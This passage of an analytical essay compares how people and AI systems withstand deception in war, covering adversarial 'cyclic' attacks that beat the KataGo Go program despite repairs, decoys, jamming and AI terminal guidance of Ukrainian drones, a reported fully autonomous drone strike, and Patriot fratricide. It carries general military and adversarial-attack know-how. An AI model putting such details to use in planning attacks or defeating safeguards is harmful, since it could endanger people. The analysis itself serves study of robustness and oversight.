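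The board game Go offers better evidence on whether engineers can close such gaps, because researchers can run thousands of games and count the wins. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when Wang and colleagues began their study, learned by playing against itself and became far better than any human.

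Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see its weights. The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained the attacker again.

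The second attack was harder to stop. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and it often falls only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" attack won 97 percent of games even when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. Deeper search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

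The attacker is otherwise a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine free stones at the start. Amateurs can win this way too, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the team's later work.

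The attack also worked against other programs. Without retraining, the attacking program beat Leela Zero in 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent. People who understood the idea had much more success and have used it to beat several top programs.

This is a rare case in which people and a machine faced the same opponent, and the people were much harder to fool. The comparison is limited because the opponent had trained only against KataGo. Nobody can practice millions of times against a human player who never changes, so no one knows what strange strategies such training would find against people. This difference also points to an advantage for people in war, since an enemy that obtains a copy of a drone's software can rehearse against it as often as it likes, which isn't possible with a human sentry.

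### Repairs that stopped only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the cyclic attack to about 0.08 percent of its practice games. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 of its test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47 percent of the time.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each one. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of finding an attack and then repairing the program. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network, which mainly processes small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

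| Defense | Games lost to the original attack | Games lost to a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent | 90%, or 42% with very deep search |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs searched to different depths in these tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses. In every row, though, the defense nearly eliminated losses to the old attack but failed against a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. One instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no good reason.

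In the nine-round defense, training the program to resist known attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing used to find them. But developing a new attack on the finished program took only a fraction of the computing used to build the program, as little as 5 percent in one case. That attack won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move and 4 percent when it searched 4,096. More search time can therefore make a program safer, but a drone in the last seconds of its approach has little time for extra searching.

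Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, cutting the original attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent in games that started from ring positions. But they did not train a new attacker against their design, and earlier defenses had also done well until someone trained new attackers against them. KataGo has since also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but there appears to be no public test of the new networks against newly trained attackers.

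KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but the fundamental problem is unsolved. Rings are rare when a program plays itself, and they vary in size, the space inside them and how they touch other groups. Training on some combinations doesn't reliably carry over to the rest. Wu says rings can confuse people at first too, but people usually understand the idea quickly once someone explains it.

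Tseng and colleagues expected a robust Go program to be easy to build, since an attacker can make only legal moves and the program already plays far better than people. On a battlefield, the enemy can change almost anything, including what the cameras see. The Go attackers, however, could practice without limit against an opponent that never changed, while an enemy without a copy of the military's software would have to learn from real encounters, which are slow and expensive.

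### How armies deceive people

People are usually deceived by something that supports what they already believe. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in southeast England, across the water from Calais. They gave it dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and a famous commander, George Patton, while double agents sent matching reports to Germany. The German command already expected an attack at Calais, and it kept a large force there for weeks after the real landings.

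A feint with real troops can work in the same way. In 1991, American Marines on ships off Kuwait prepared for a landing that never took place, and Iraq kept several divisions guarding the coast. Simple copies of equipment still work. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden models of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

These cases show that people are easy enough to deceive that armies plan for it. They don't provide a human error rate, because successful deceptions become famous and few people record the failed ones, such as a dummy tank that an observer recognized at once.

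A machine can spread a deception aimed at people. CSIS describes Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes intercepted Russian radio conversations and extracts details such as locations, reducing the human labor by an estimated 99 percent. If Russian troops broadcast false conversations, the system could add nonexistent units to the map. Fewer people would have listened to the recordings, so there would be less chance of someone noticing that they sounded rehearsed. Drone crews can check the reported location and catch the error if a drone is available and the Russians haven't also placed decoys there.

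### The same decoy, seen by a person and a program

The CSIS paper makes the clearest claim that software resists such tricks better than people do. It says that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye", but later says that inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage confuse both recognition programs and human operators. The paper draws on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell software.

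Software could plausibly be harder to deceive than a person when it receives information that the person doesn't. An inflatable tank may look real but lack the heat of an engine, and a program that combines ordinary and infrared images could use that difference to identify the decoy. A person looking at both images could do the same, so some of the advantage would come from the extra camera rather than the software. Software may help more when the image is small and blurred or the operator is exhausted.

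No public test appears to have shown trained soldiers and current software the same decoys. Such a test would have to measure two rates: the share of real targets that each one attacks, $h$, and the share of decoys that each one attacks, $f$. If the enemy puts out $d$ decoys for every real target, then:

$$\text{share of attacks that hit real targets} = \frac{h}{h + d f}$$

If an observer, human or machine, attacks 90 percent of real tanks and 50 percent of dummies, then 64 percent of its attacks are on real tanks when there is one dummy per tank, and 31 percent when there are four. An enemy can therefore make up for poor decoys by building more of them.

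Better recognition of dummies greatly increases the share of attacks that are on real tanks. If the observer attacks only 10 percent of the dummies, that share is 69 percent even with four dummies for each real tank. But if the observer achieves this partly by becoming more cautious, and 40 percent of real tanks escape attack as a result, the share is 60 percent. A claim that software counters decoys therefore means little without the software's success rate on real targets.

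### How quickly each recovers

Once an army discovers a trick, its engineers can update software quickly. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for updating an AI model at hours, compared with weeks to months for other software patches and decades for replacing hardware. Collecting examples of the new trick can take much longer than installing the update. CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to record enough of a new weapon's sound, and can then update every station remotely.

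People can often adjust to a new deception after hearing a one-sentence warning. A warning to check whether a tank has left tracks in the mud can go out by radio the same day, and soldiers can apply it to types of dummy tank they have never seen. Wu's comparison of how people and networks learn about rings suggests the same advantage. But good measurements of how quickly troops absorb such warnings are hard to find. Some soldiers will miss the message or forget it, and others may become so suspicious that they fail to attack real tanks.

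The race between deception and recovery can be added to the hypothetical comparison. Suppose the enemy introduces a new trick every $T$ days, and that recovery takes $r$ days, during which every case counts as unfamiliar. The share of unfamiliar cases is then $u = r/T$. If the machine needs eight days, a week to collect data and a day to retrain and distribute the software, and people need two, then:

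$$S_{\text{machine}} = 0.95 - 0.45\,\frac{8}{T}, \qquad S_{\text{person}} = 0.85 - 0.15\,\frac{2}{T}$$

The machine and the person succeed equally often when $T$, the time the enemy needs to come up with each new trick, is 33 days. At 60 days, the machine succeeds 89 percent of the time and the person about 85 percent. At ten days, the machine falls to 59 percent while the person stays at 82 percent. Faster data collection would help the machine much more than improving its score in familiar conditions, since that score is already close to the maximum.

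The calculation assumes that everyone recovers fully and at once. Machines running the same software come closer to this than people do, provided jamming doesn't block the update. Until the update arrives, the same trick can make many machines fail together, which is less likely among human crews.

Recovery also can't begin until someone notices the deception. A drone that destroys a plywood truck may send back a convincing picture of a burning vehicle, and its operators may record a success. Engineers would then have no reason to collect new data, and might even label the picture "truck" and add it to the training set.

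## Jamming and the record of AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Unlike decoys, which mislead a pilot or program about the battlefield, jamming can stop an attack even when the pilot knows exactly where the target is. It drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone or blocks satellite navigation. Terminal guidance software steers the drone over the last stretch without needing the radio link. In Ukraine, reported hit rates rise from 10–20 percent without this software to 70–80 percent with it. The gain could come from continuing to work under jamming or from steadier steering, and only steadier steering would show that the program flies better than a person.

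### A radio link that fails near the target

The most common attack drone in the war is the FPV (first-person-view) drone. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), who had served as an officer in Slovakia, describes his six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. Each drone had four propellers, a forward-facing camera and up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The pilot watched the camera's picture through goggles and steered by radio, often from as far as 10 kilometers away. To save money, manufacturers left out even a compass, so a navigator told the pilot where to go. The pilot gets only one try because the drone destroys itself in the attack.

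A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone uses. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the strength of the jammer's signal at the drone, compared with the pilot's, is:

$$\frac{\text{jammer's signal}}{\text{pilot's signal}} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

Here $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's radio, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. At equal power, a jammer 200 meters from the drone reaches it with a signal 1,600 times stronger than that of a pilot 8 kilometers away. A small portable jammer can therefore protect the truck that carries it. CSIS puts the reach of such jammers at roughly 200 to 300 meters, and Russia also uses larger ones that cover much wider areas.

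Hills and buildings can cut the link without any help from an enemy, because a drone near the ground drops out of the pilot's line of sight. Jajcay's team sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and relied on its momentum. He also kept a record of how the team's flights ended:

| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
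| Hit the target, but the warhead failed | About 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else, including pilot error and dead batteries | About 10% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it is only approximate.

### How terminal guidance finishes the attack

CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian system, VGI-9, that turns an ordinary FPV drone into a partly self-guided one. An attack goes like this:

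1. The pilot flies toward the target area, watching the video and a display that compares the radio signal with the noise.
2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot finds a target in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on to it.
4. The computer on board steers the drone into the target. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

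A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. One of its algorithms follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jammer's range. If the lock works from 500 meters and the jammer reaches 300 meters, the pilot of a drone flying at 25 meters per second has eight seconds to lock on. Onboard steering also removes the delay in the radio link, which CSIS says can be two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometers per hour travels 33 to 50 meters in that time.

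Locking on to a target from far away is difficult because cheap cameras show little detail at a distance. Suppose a camera covers 120 degrees with 720 pixels across. A 5-meter car seen side-on fills about 17 pixels at 100 meters, but only three or four at 500 meters. With so few pixels, software can easily confuse the target with whatever is next to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armored vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

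Some newer systems also correct the pilot's aim. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that his drone's software could now recognize cars and motorcycles. If he marked a point near a car from 2 or 3 kilometers away, the software would shift the aim to the car. This helps when there is only one car, but if there are two, the software may determine which one the drone hits, even though a person formally chose the target.

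### Hit rates and the number of drones per hit

Some of the best-known figures for piloted drones come from a Reuters story of November 2024, which The Christian Science Monitor published as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters the figures in July 2024, called jamming the main problem, and predicted that AI could raise the hit rate to around 80 percent. CSIS published its figures, also from interviews, in March 2025.

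| Source | Flights | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, July 2024 | Most FPV units | 30–50% |
| Same official | New pilots | As low as 10% |
| Jajcay, 2024–2025 | One team, flights that took off | 43% |
| Jajcay | Same team, including missions it had to decline | 20–30% |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Most small, cheap FPV missions | 10–15% |
| CSIS | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
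| CSIS | Drones without guidance | 10–20% |
| CSIS | Drones with guidance | 70–80% |

The official said most units had a success rate of 30–50 percent, while CSIS said highly skilled pilots usually achieved that range at best. Conditions may have worsened between the two reports, or the sources may have counted differently, which can change the rate considerably. For example, the success rate of Jajcay's team fell from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had turned down because of weather, technical faults or interference.

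On average, the number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate:

$$\text{drones per hit} = \frac{1}{p}$$

At a 15 percent hit rate, one hit takes an average of about 6.7 drones, and at 75 percent about 1.3. CSIS reports a similar change, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. A commander who wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit needs 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one, if the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because a jammer that stopped the first drone will probably still be running when the second arrives.

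Guidance would save a lot of money even if it helped much less than CSIS reports. Jajcay estimates that a flight costs about $500, so a $100 module adds a fifth to the cost. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 percent to more than 18 percent.

The 70–80 percent figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. According to CSIS, interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on it, but some of those interviewees make or sell the equipment. The official's forecast of about 80 percent had also been public for months by then, so some interviewees may have been repeating it. CSIS also says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent, but not a rise from 10 percent, which would be at least sevenfold.

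Jamming also makes hits harder to count. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which had sold more than 15,000 guidance units by late 2024, told Reuters that his company could not always confirm strikes because of the jamming around valuable targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. In a hypothetical case, a unit launches 100 guided drones and loses the video from 60 of them before impact. If 30 of the other 40 hit, the observed hit rate is 75 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 percent, if all 60 missed, to 90 percent, if all 60 hit.

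Commanders also choose which drone to send against each target. Most of Jajcay's flights were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and many of those targets had presumably stopped moving. In 2024 Ukraine was using its guided drones mainly in special operations, which probably had better crews and preparation but also harder targets. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned guided and piloted drones to similar targets, so these differences could have raised or lowered the apparent gain from guidance.

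### Surviving jamming or flying better

Take a pilot who hits 80 percent of targets when the link holds, and suppose the link survives 30 percent of flights. A program hits 65 percent of targets whether the link survives or not. These numbers are invented, but they show how a comparison can mislead:

$$S_{\text{pilot}} = 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.24, \qquad S_{\text{program}} = 0.65$$

The program hits almost three times as often as the pilot. Without jamming, the pilot does better, hitting 80 percent of the time compared with the program's 65 percent. The two would hit equally often if the pilot's link survived about 81 percent of flights, since $0.65/0.80 \approx 0.81$. The program's lead here comes entirely from its ability to survive jamming, and its worse steering reduces that lead.

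An officer called Michael, who commanded the Ukrainian National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, said that a skilled pilot with good, properly adjusted equipment could match the 80 percent hit rate that developers claimed for their guided drones. Euromaidan Press quoted him in its summary of an article that David Hambling wrote for *Forbes* in early 2025. Michael's unit had tried the guidance only "a couple of times", with inconclusive results, so his evidence is limited.

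Michael's 80 percent seems to contradict the 30–50 percent that CSIS gives for highly skilled pilots. Both could be right if he meant flights on which the link held. The link would then have to survive between 38 and 63 percent of flights:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.80} \approx 0.38, \qquad \frac{0.50}{0.80} \approx 0.63$$

Other accounts give figures in or near that range. Hambling reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones, and Jajcay recorded that about 63 percent of flights escaped both jamming and interference.

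If the link survives half of all flights, a skilled pilot who hits 80 percent with a working link hits 40 percent overall. A new pilot who hits 10 percent overall would hit 20 percent with a working link. Guidance at 75 percent then means something different for each of them:

| Pilot | Radio link, with jamming | Link that never fails | Guided drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 40% | 80% | 75% |
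| New | 10% | 20% | 75% |

A better link is all the skilled pilot needs, but the new pilot would still miss four times out of five with a perfect link, so most of the new pilot's improvement depends on the program's steering. This assumes that a new pilot can bring the drone close enough to lock on. CSIS reports that people can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. The standard Ukrainian course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, and Jajcay found that graduates still needed more experience. An army that is losing pilots faster than it can train them may therefore gain more from guidance than its best unit would.

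Jajcay's flight record allows a rough check of the CSIS figure for guided drones. Excluding the 37 percent of flights lost to jamming or interference, his team hit the target on 43 of every 63 flights, or 68 percent. That is close to the lower end of the CSIS figure, and human pilots flew all of the team's drones. If every remaining drone had reached its target, with no piloting errors or dead batteries, the rate would have been 81 percent, because some warheads would still have failed. For this team, protection from jamming would have added 25 percentage points to the hit rate, and perfect flying at most 13 more.

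The check relies on one man's count for one team, and his categories may overlap. He also writes that even experienced pilots routinely miss or crash into trees, which is hard to reconcile with the small share of flights in the last row of his table. He may have counted some crashes as jamming because they followed a weak signal. Still, the calculation agrees with Michael's estimate. For experienced crews, most of the reported gain probably comes from surviving jamming.

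### Keeping the pilot and replacing the radio

An army can also avoid radio jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a glass thread as it flies and sends commands and video through it, so jammers can't interfere. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews, Molloy traces the first documented Russian use to March 2024. Ukraine copied the idea about a week later. The usual range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometers, and some drones have since reached 40 to 50.

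The cable also works where radio doesn't. Soldiers told Molloy that they could fly these drones down stairs and into basements, or land one beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. But the spool is heavy and the cable catches on trees, so pilots in wooded areas have to fly slowly. Soldiers on the ground have also shot some of these drones down with shotguns. In 2025 Jajcay said they cost about twice as much as comparable radio drones. He had not flown one himself, but several pilots told him they avoided these drones because they were so hard to fly.

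The Institute for the Study of War reported that when jamming became severe, both armies turned to these drones instead of waiting for guidance software to improve. In June 2025 it concluded that neither side had yet used AI-guided drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw". He said it usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target, had trouble following moving ones and could not recognize anything from 500 meters. CSIS had reported three months earlier that such systems could recognize targets from an average of 1 kilometer in combat. The two accounts may describe different cameras and products, but the gap is a reason for caution about manufacturers' figures.

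A fiber-optic drone would provide a fairer human baseline than a radio drone, because the pilot's link survives jamming. No one appears to have published hit rates for fiber-optic and AI-guided drones against the same kinds of targets. Such a comparison should also count wrongful attacks, which none of the hit rates above include. A pilot with a cable can turn away if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, but nobody can call off a guided drone that has lost its link.

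### Guided drones in 2026

Guided drones became much more common over the following year. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Terminal guidance spread to FPV drones in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, defines mid-range drones as one-way attack drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometers. The best known is the American-designed Hornet. RSIS counts 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

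These reports give numbers of strikes but not of launches. President Zelensky said that mid-range strikes had quadrupled between February and April, and NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, quotes commanders who credit the Hornet with a tenfold rise in successful strikes in some areas. A unit that launched ten times as many drones could get the same result with no change in its hit rate. AI's contribution is also unclear. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that it is very difficult to establish the software's role in deciding to strike, and the manufacturer would not comment on how the drone flies itself.

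The closest thing to a controlled trial came in September 2026, when Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defense technology cluster, tested guidance systems from seven companies under the same rules. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and attack it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. A year earlier, the manufacturer who called the technology raw had said FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets from 500 meters, so this is progress, at least for the larger drones in the test.

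The result says less about the exact hit rate. A system that hits with probability $p$ passes with probability:

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| True hit rate of every system | Chance that one system passes | Chance that six or more of seven pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 75% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 97% | 98% |

The result would be unlikely at rates of 50 percent or lower, but it is consistent with rates from about 60 to 90 percent. The ministry did not publish the number of hits. Neither its account nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions jamming, decoys or pilots flying the same course for comparison. The ministry also announced that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but again did not say how many drones failed.

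AI guidance is also used in air defense. In June 2026 Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a drone that intercepts Shaheds, the large one-way attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. According to *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine* (Levytska, 2026), the interceptor automates 95 percent of the process from launch to destruction and had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region. The operator selects a target with one click, and the software recognizes the Shahed and steers the interceptor toward it on the final approach.

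That 95 percent is a share of the work, not a hit rate, and Ukraine has not said how many interceptors missed. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* also mentions that Ukraine shoots down 95 percent of Shaheds, but that figure covers all of the country's defenses. Still, intercepting Shaheds suits a machine. A drone against the sky is easier to pick out than a truck among trees. The newest jet-powered Shaheds fly at 500 to 600 kilometers per hour, and at 550 one covers about 34 meters in the 220 milliseconds an expert racing pilot needs to react. Russia has also begun fitting Shaheds with jammers that would disrupt a piloted interceptor as it closed in.

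### What still stops a guided drone

Terminal guidance protects only the last part of the flight. Let $a$ be the chance that a drone gets close enough to lock on and $L$ the chance that the link survives after that. If a pilot with a working link hits with probability $q$ and the program with probability $h$, then:

$$S_{\text{guided}} = a\,h, \qquad S_{\text{piloted}} = a\,L\,q$$

Under the earlier invented numbers, a drone that gets close enough to its target hits it 65 percent of the time with guidance on the last stretch and 24 percent with a pilot. If jamming or some other problem stops half the drones on the way, the rates fall to 32.5 and 12 percent. Guidance keeps its relative lead, but the army gets half as many hits. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that Russia had placed jammers along the front line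 instead of near the targets, so drones were losing contact soon after launch.

Cruise control carries a drone through a narrow jammed zone on the way to its target, and some longer-range drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Radios have also improved. Molloy reports that FPV drones mainly used 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 and later spread across a range of about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that has to cover a wider range puts less power into each part of it, and Russia and Ukraine don't have enough jammers along the front to cover everything. Better radios also help human pilots, which reduces the advantage of AI guidance.

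An enemy can also make the target harder to see. Michael's unit found that the software could lock on only when a target stood out clearly from its background. Summer foliage made locking on especially hard, and guided drones had trouble following soldiers through woods. He thought the drones would be more useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of soldiers on roads. The mid-range campaign of 2026 has largely followed that pattern, since trucks on open highways are among the easiest targets in the war to track. Its success therefore doesn't show that the software now works in the conditions where it failed in Michael's tests.

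Shooting down a drone works whether a pilot or a program is steering it. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports Russian assessments that nets along roads don't stop the Hornet and that rifle fire seldom does unless it hits the controller, the battery or the warhead. Interceptor drones work best. RSIS concluded in July 2026 that Russian jamming had not kept pace with guided drones, so Russia has a strong reason to work harder on physical defenses.

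### Drones that chose their own targets

In all the Ukrainian strikes and tests described so far, a person was meant to pick the target or approve the attack. The original report of an exception, by Matthew Sparkes, appeared in New Scientist on June 10, 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice with the same title as that report, attributes the claim to a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

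Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported a one-off mission in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Two months later, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and still treated it as unconfirmed.

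Even if the account is accurate, a hit rate can't be calculated from it. Two deaths from ten drones might mean two hits and eight failures, or one drone that killed both men and several others that struck vehicles or empty positions. The instruction to destroy everything also made the drones' task much easier than a pilot's, because they did not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians or Russians from Ukrainians. The safety of using them depended entirely on whether the people who launched them were right about who was in the area.

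## Whether people can catch machine errors before they spread

A guided drone that nobody can call off can hit the wrong target only once, but other weapons can repeat a mistake until they run out of ammunition or somebody stops them. Scharre (2016) uses this difference to argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a person but can still do more harm if nobody can step in.

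### How far a fault can spread

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a faulty weapon can do before a person corrects it. It depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast and how far away it can attack, and how long people take to notice and respond. For a group of machines with the same fault, a simple version is:

$$D = n \times \min(r\,t,\ m)$$

Here $D$ is the number of wrongful attacks, $n$ is the number of machines, $r$ is how many attacks each makes per hour, $t$ is the number of hours until someone stops them, and $m$ is the number of missiles each one carries. Suppose twenty drones each carry four missiles and fire one every ten minutes, and a fault makes them attack the wrong vehicles. They make 20 wrongful attacks if a supervisor stops them after ten minutes, and 80 if nobody can reach them. The supervisor prevents three-quarters of the wrongful attacks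 without making the drones more accurate.

An anti-radar weapon that searches for longer has more chances to attack the wrong target. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose likely position the crew already knows, while Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be more likely to come across a civilian radar. Both weapons destroy themselves when they attack, so a commander who learns of the first mistake can stop launching more. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake during a single flight.

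Automatic limits can replace some human supervision. In May 2010, trading programs helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10 percent within minutes, too fast for people to respond. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that pause trading after a sharp fall, and more than 1,000 were triggered on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can pause both sides, so armed forces have to build limits into their own weapons. For example, a drone might need new approval after every two attacks.

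He also worries about common-cause failure, because copies of a program share its faults. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific, a fault that nobody had found in testing shut down all their onboard computers.

In the earlier example of 100 drones that each have a 10 percent chance of failing, a commander would lose all 100 in one mission out of ten if the failures came from a single shared fault, but would lose 20 or more in only about one mission out of 500 if the faults were independent.

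The shared fault is also easier to contain if someone is watching. Suppose the commander sends the drones in ten waves of ten and cancels the rest if the whole first wave fails. The commander then loses ten drones to a shared fault instead of 100, and the average loss falls from ten drones per mission to one. This precaution doesn't reduce losses from independent faults, which take about one drone from every wave. It also works only if the commander can see that the first wave has failed and the enemy allows time for waves. It doesn't suit an attack meant to overwhelm a defense, because those drones have to arrive all at once.

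Fear and training can lead many people to make the same mistake, so human variety protects armies against failures on this scale less than Scharre thinks. He considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make precisely the same mistake. On the night of July 11, 1943, Allied gunners on and around the beaches of Sicily fired on 144 transport planes carrying American paratroopers and shot down 23. German bombers had attacked the same area earlier, and some gunners had not received the warning that friendly planes were coming. Once a few guns opened fire, others joined in. Doctrine can spread mistakes less visibly, by teaching every crew to trust the same unreliable signal.

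### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Both Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had crews who could intervene. Scharre reconstructs the two cases from investigations by the Army and by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

On March 24, a battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly also failed. The Defense Science Board wrote that this equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. The battery could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator accepted the software's classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

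An Army investigation later criticized the Patriot force for "trusting the system without question". If that habit was common across the force, another crew might well have approved the same shot, so the fault was a shared human one as well as a software one. The operator also had a strong reason to agree with the system, because an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar.

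The Army responded by keeping its batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On April 2, one of them falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare. But the battery was set to fire automatically, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not establish why the missile steered toward that aircraft.

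According to the Breaking Defense account cited earlier, the automatic mode was involved in the first incident. In Scharre's more detailed account, a person approved the first shot and the automatic mode contributed to the second. If Scharre's account is right, human approval failed to stop the first error, and the precaution taken afterward made a different error possible.

Scharre still treats the episode as a reason to keep people involved. Crews could halt their batteries after each shootdown, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly planes. The underlying problem certainly recurred. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, though nobody died. Nobody can test what an unsupervised Patriot would have done, but the record shows that people limited the damage by stopping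 the system afterward and did not catch either error beforehand.

The Patriots' record looks better or worse depending on what the two shootdowns are measured against. The shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriots' engagements in the invasion, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable". Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each shootdown. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce both losses.

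### Who follows bad advice

Laboratory studies can measure automation bias more directly, because researchers know when the machine's advice is wrong. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

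Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

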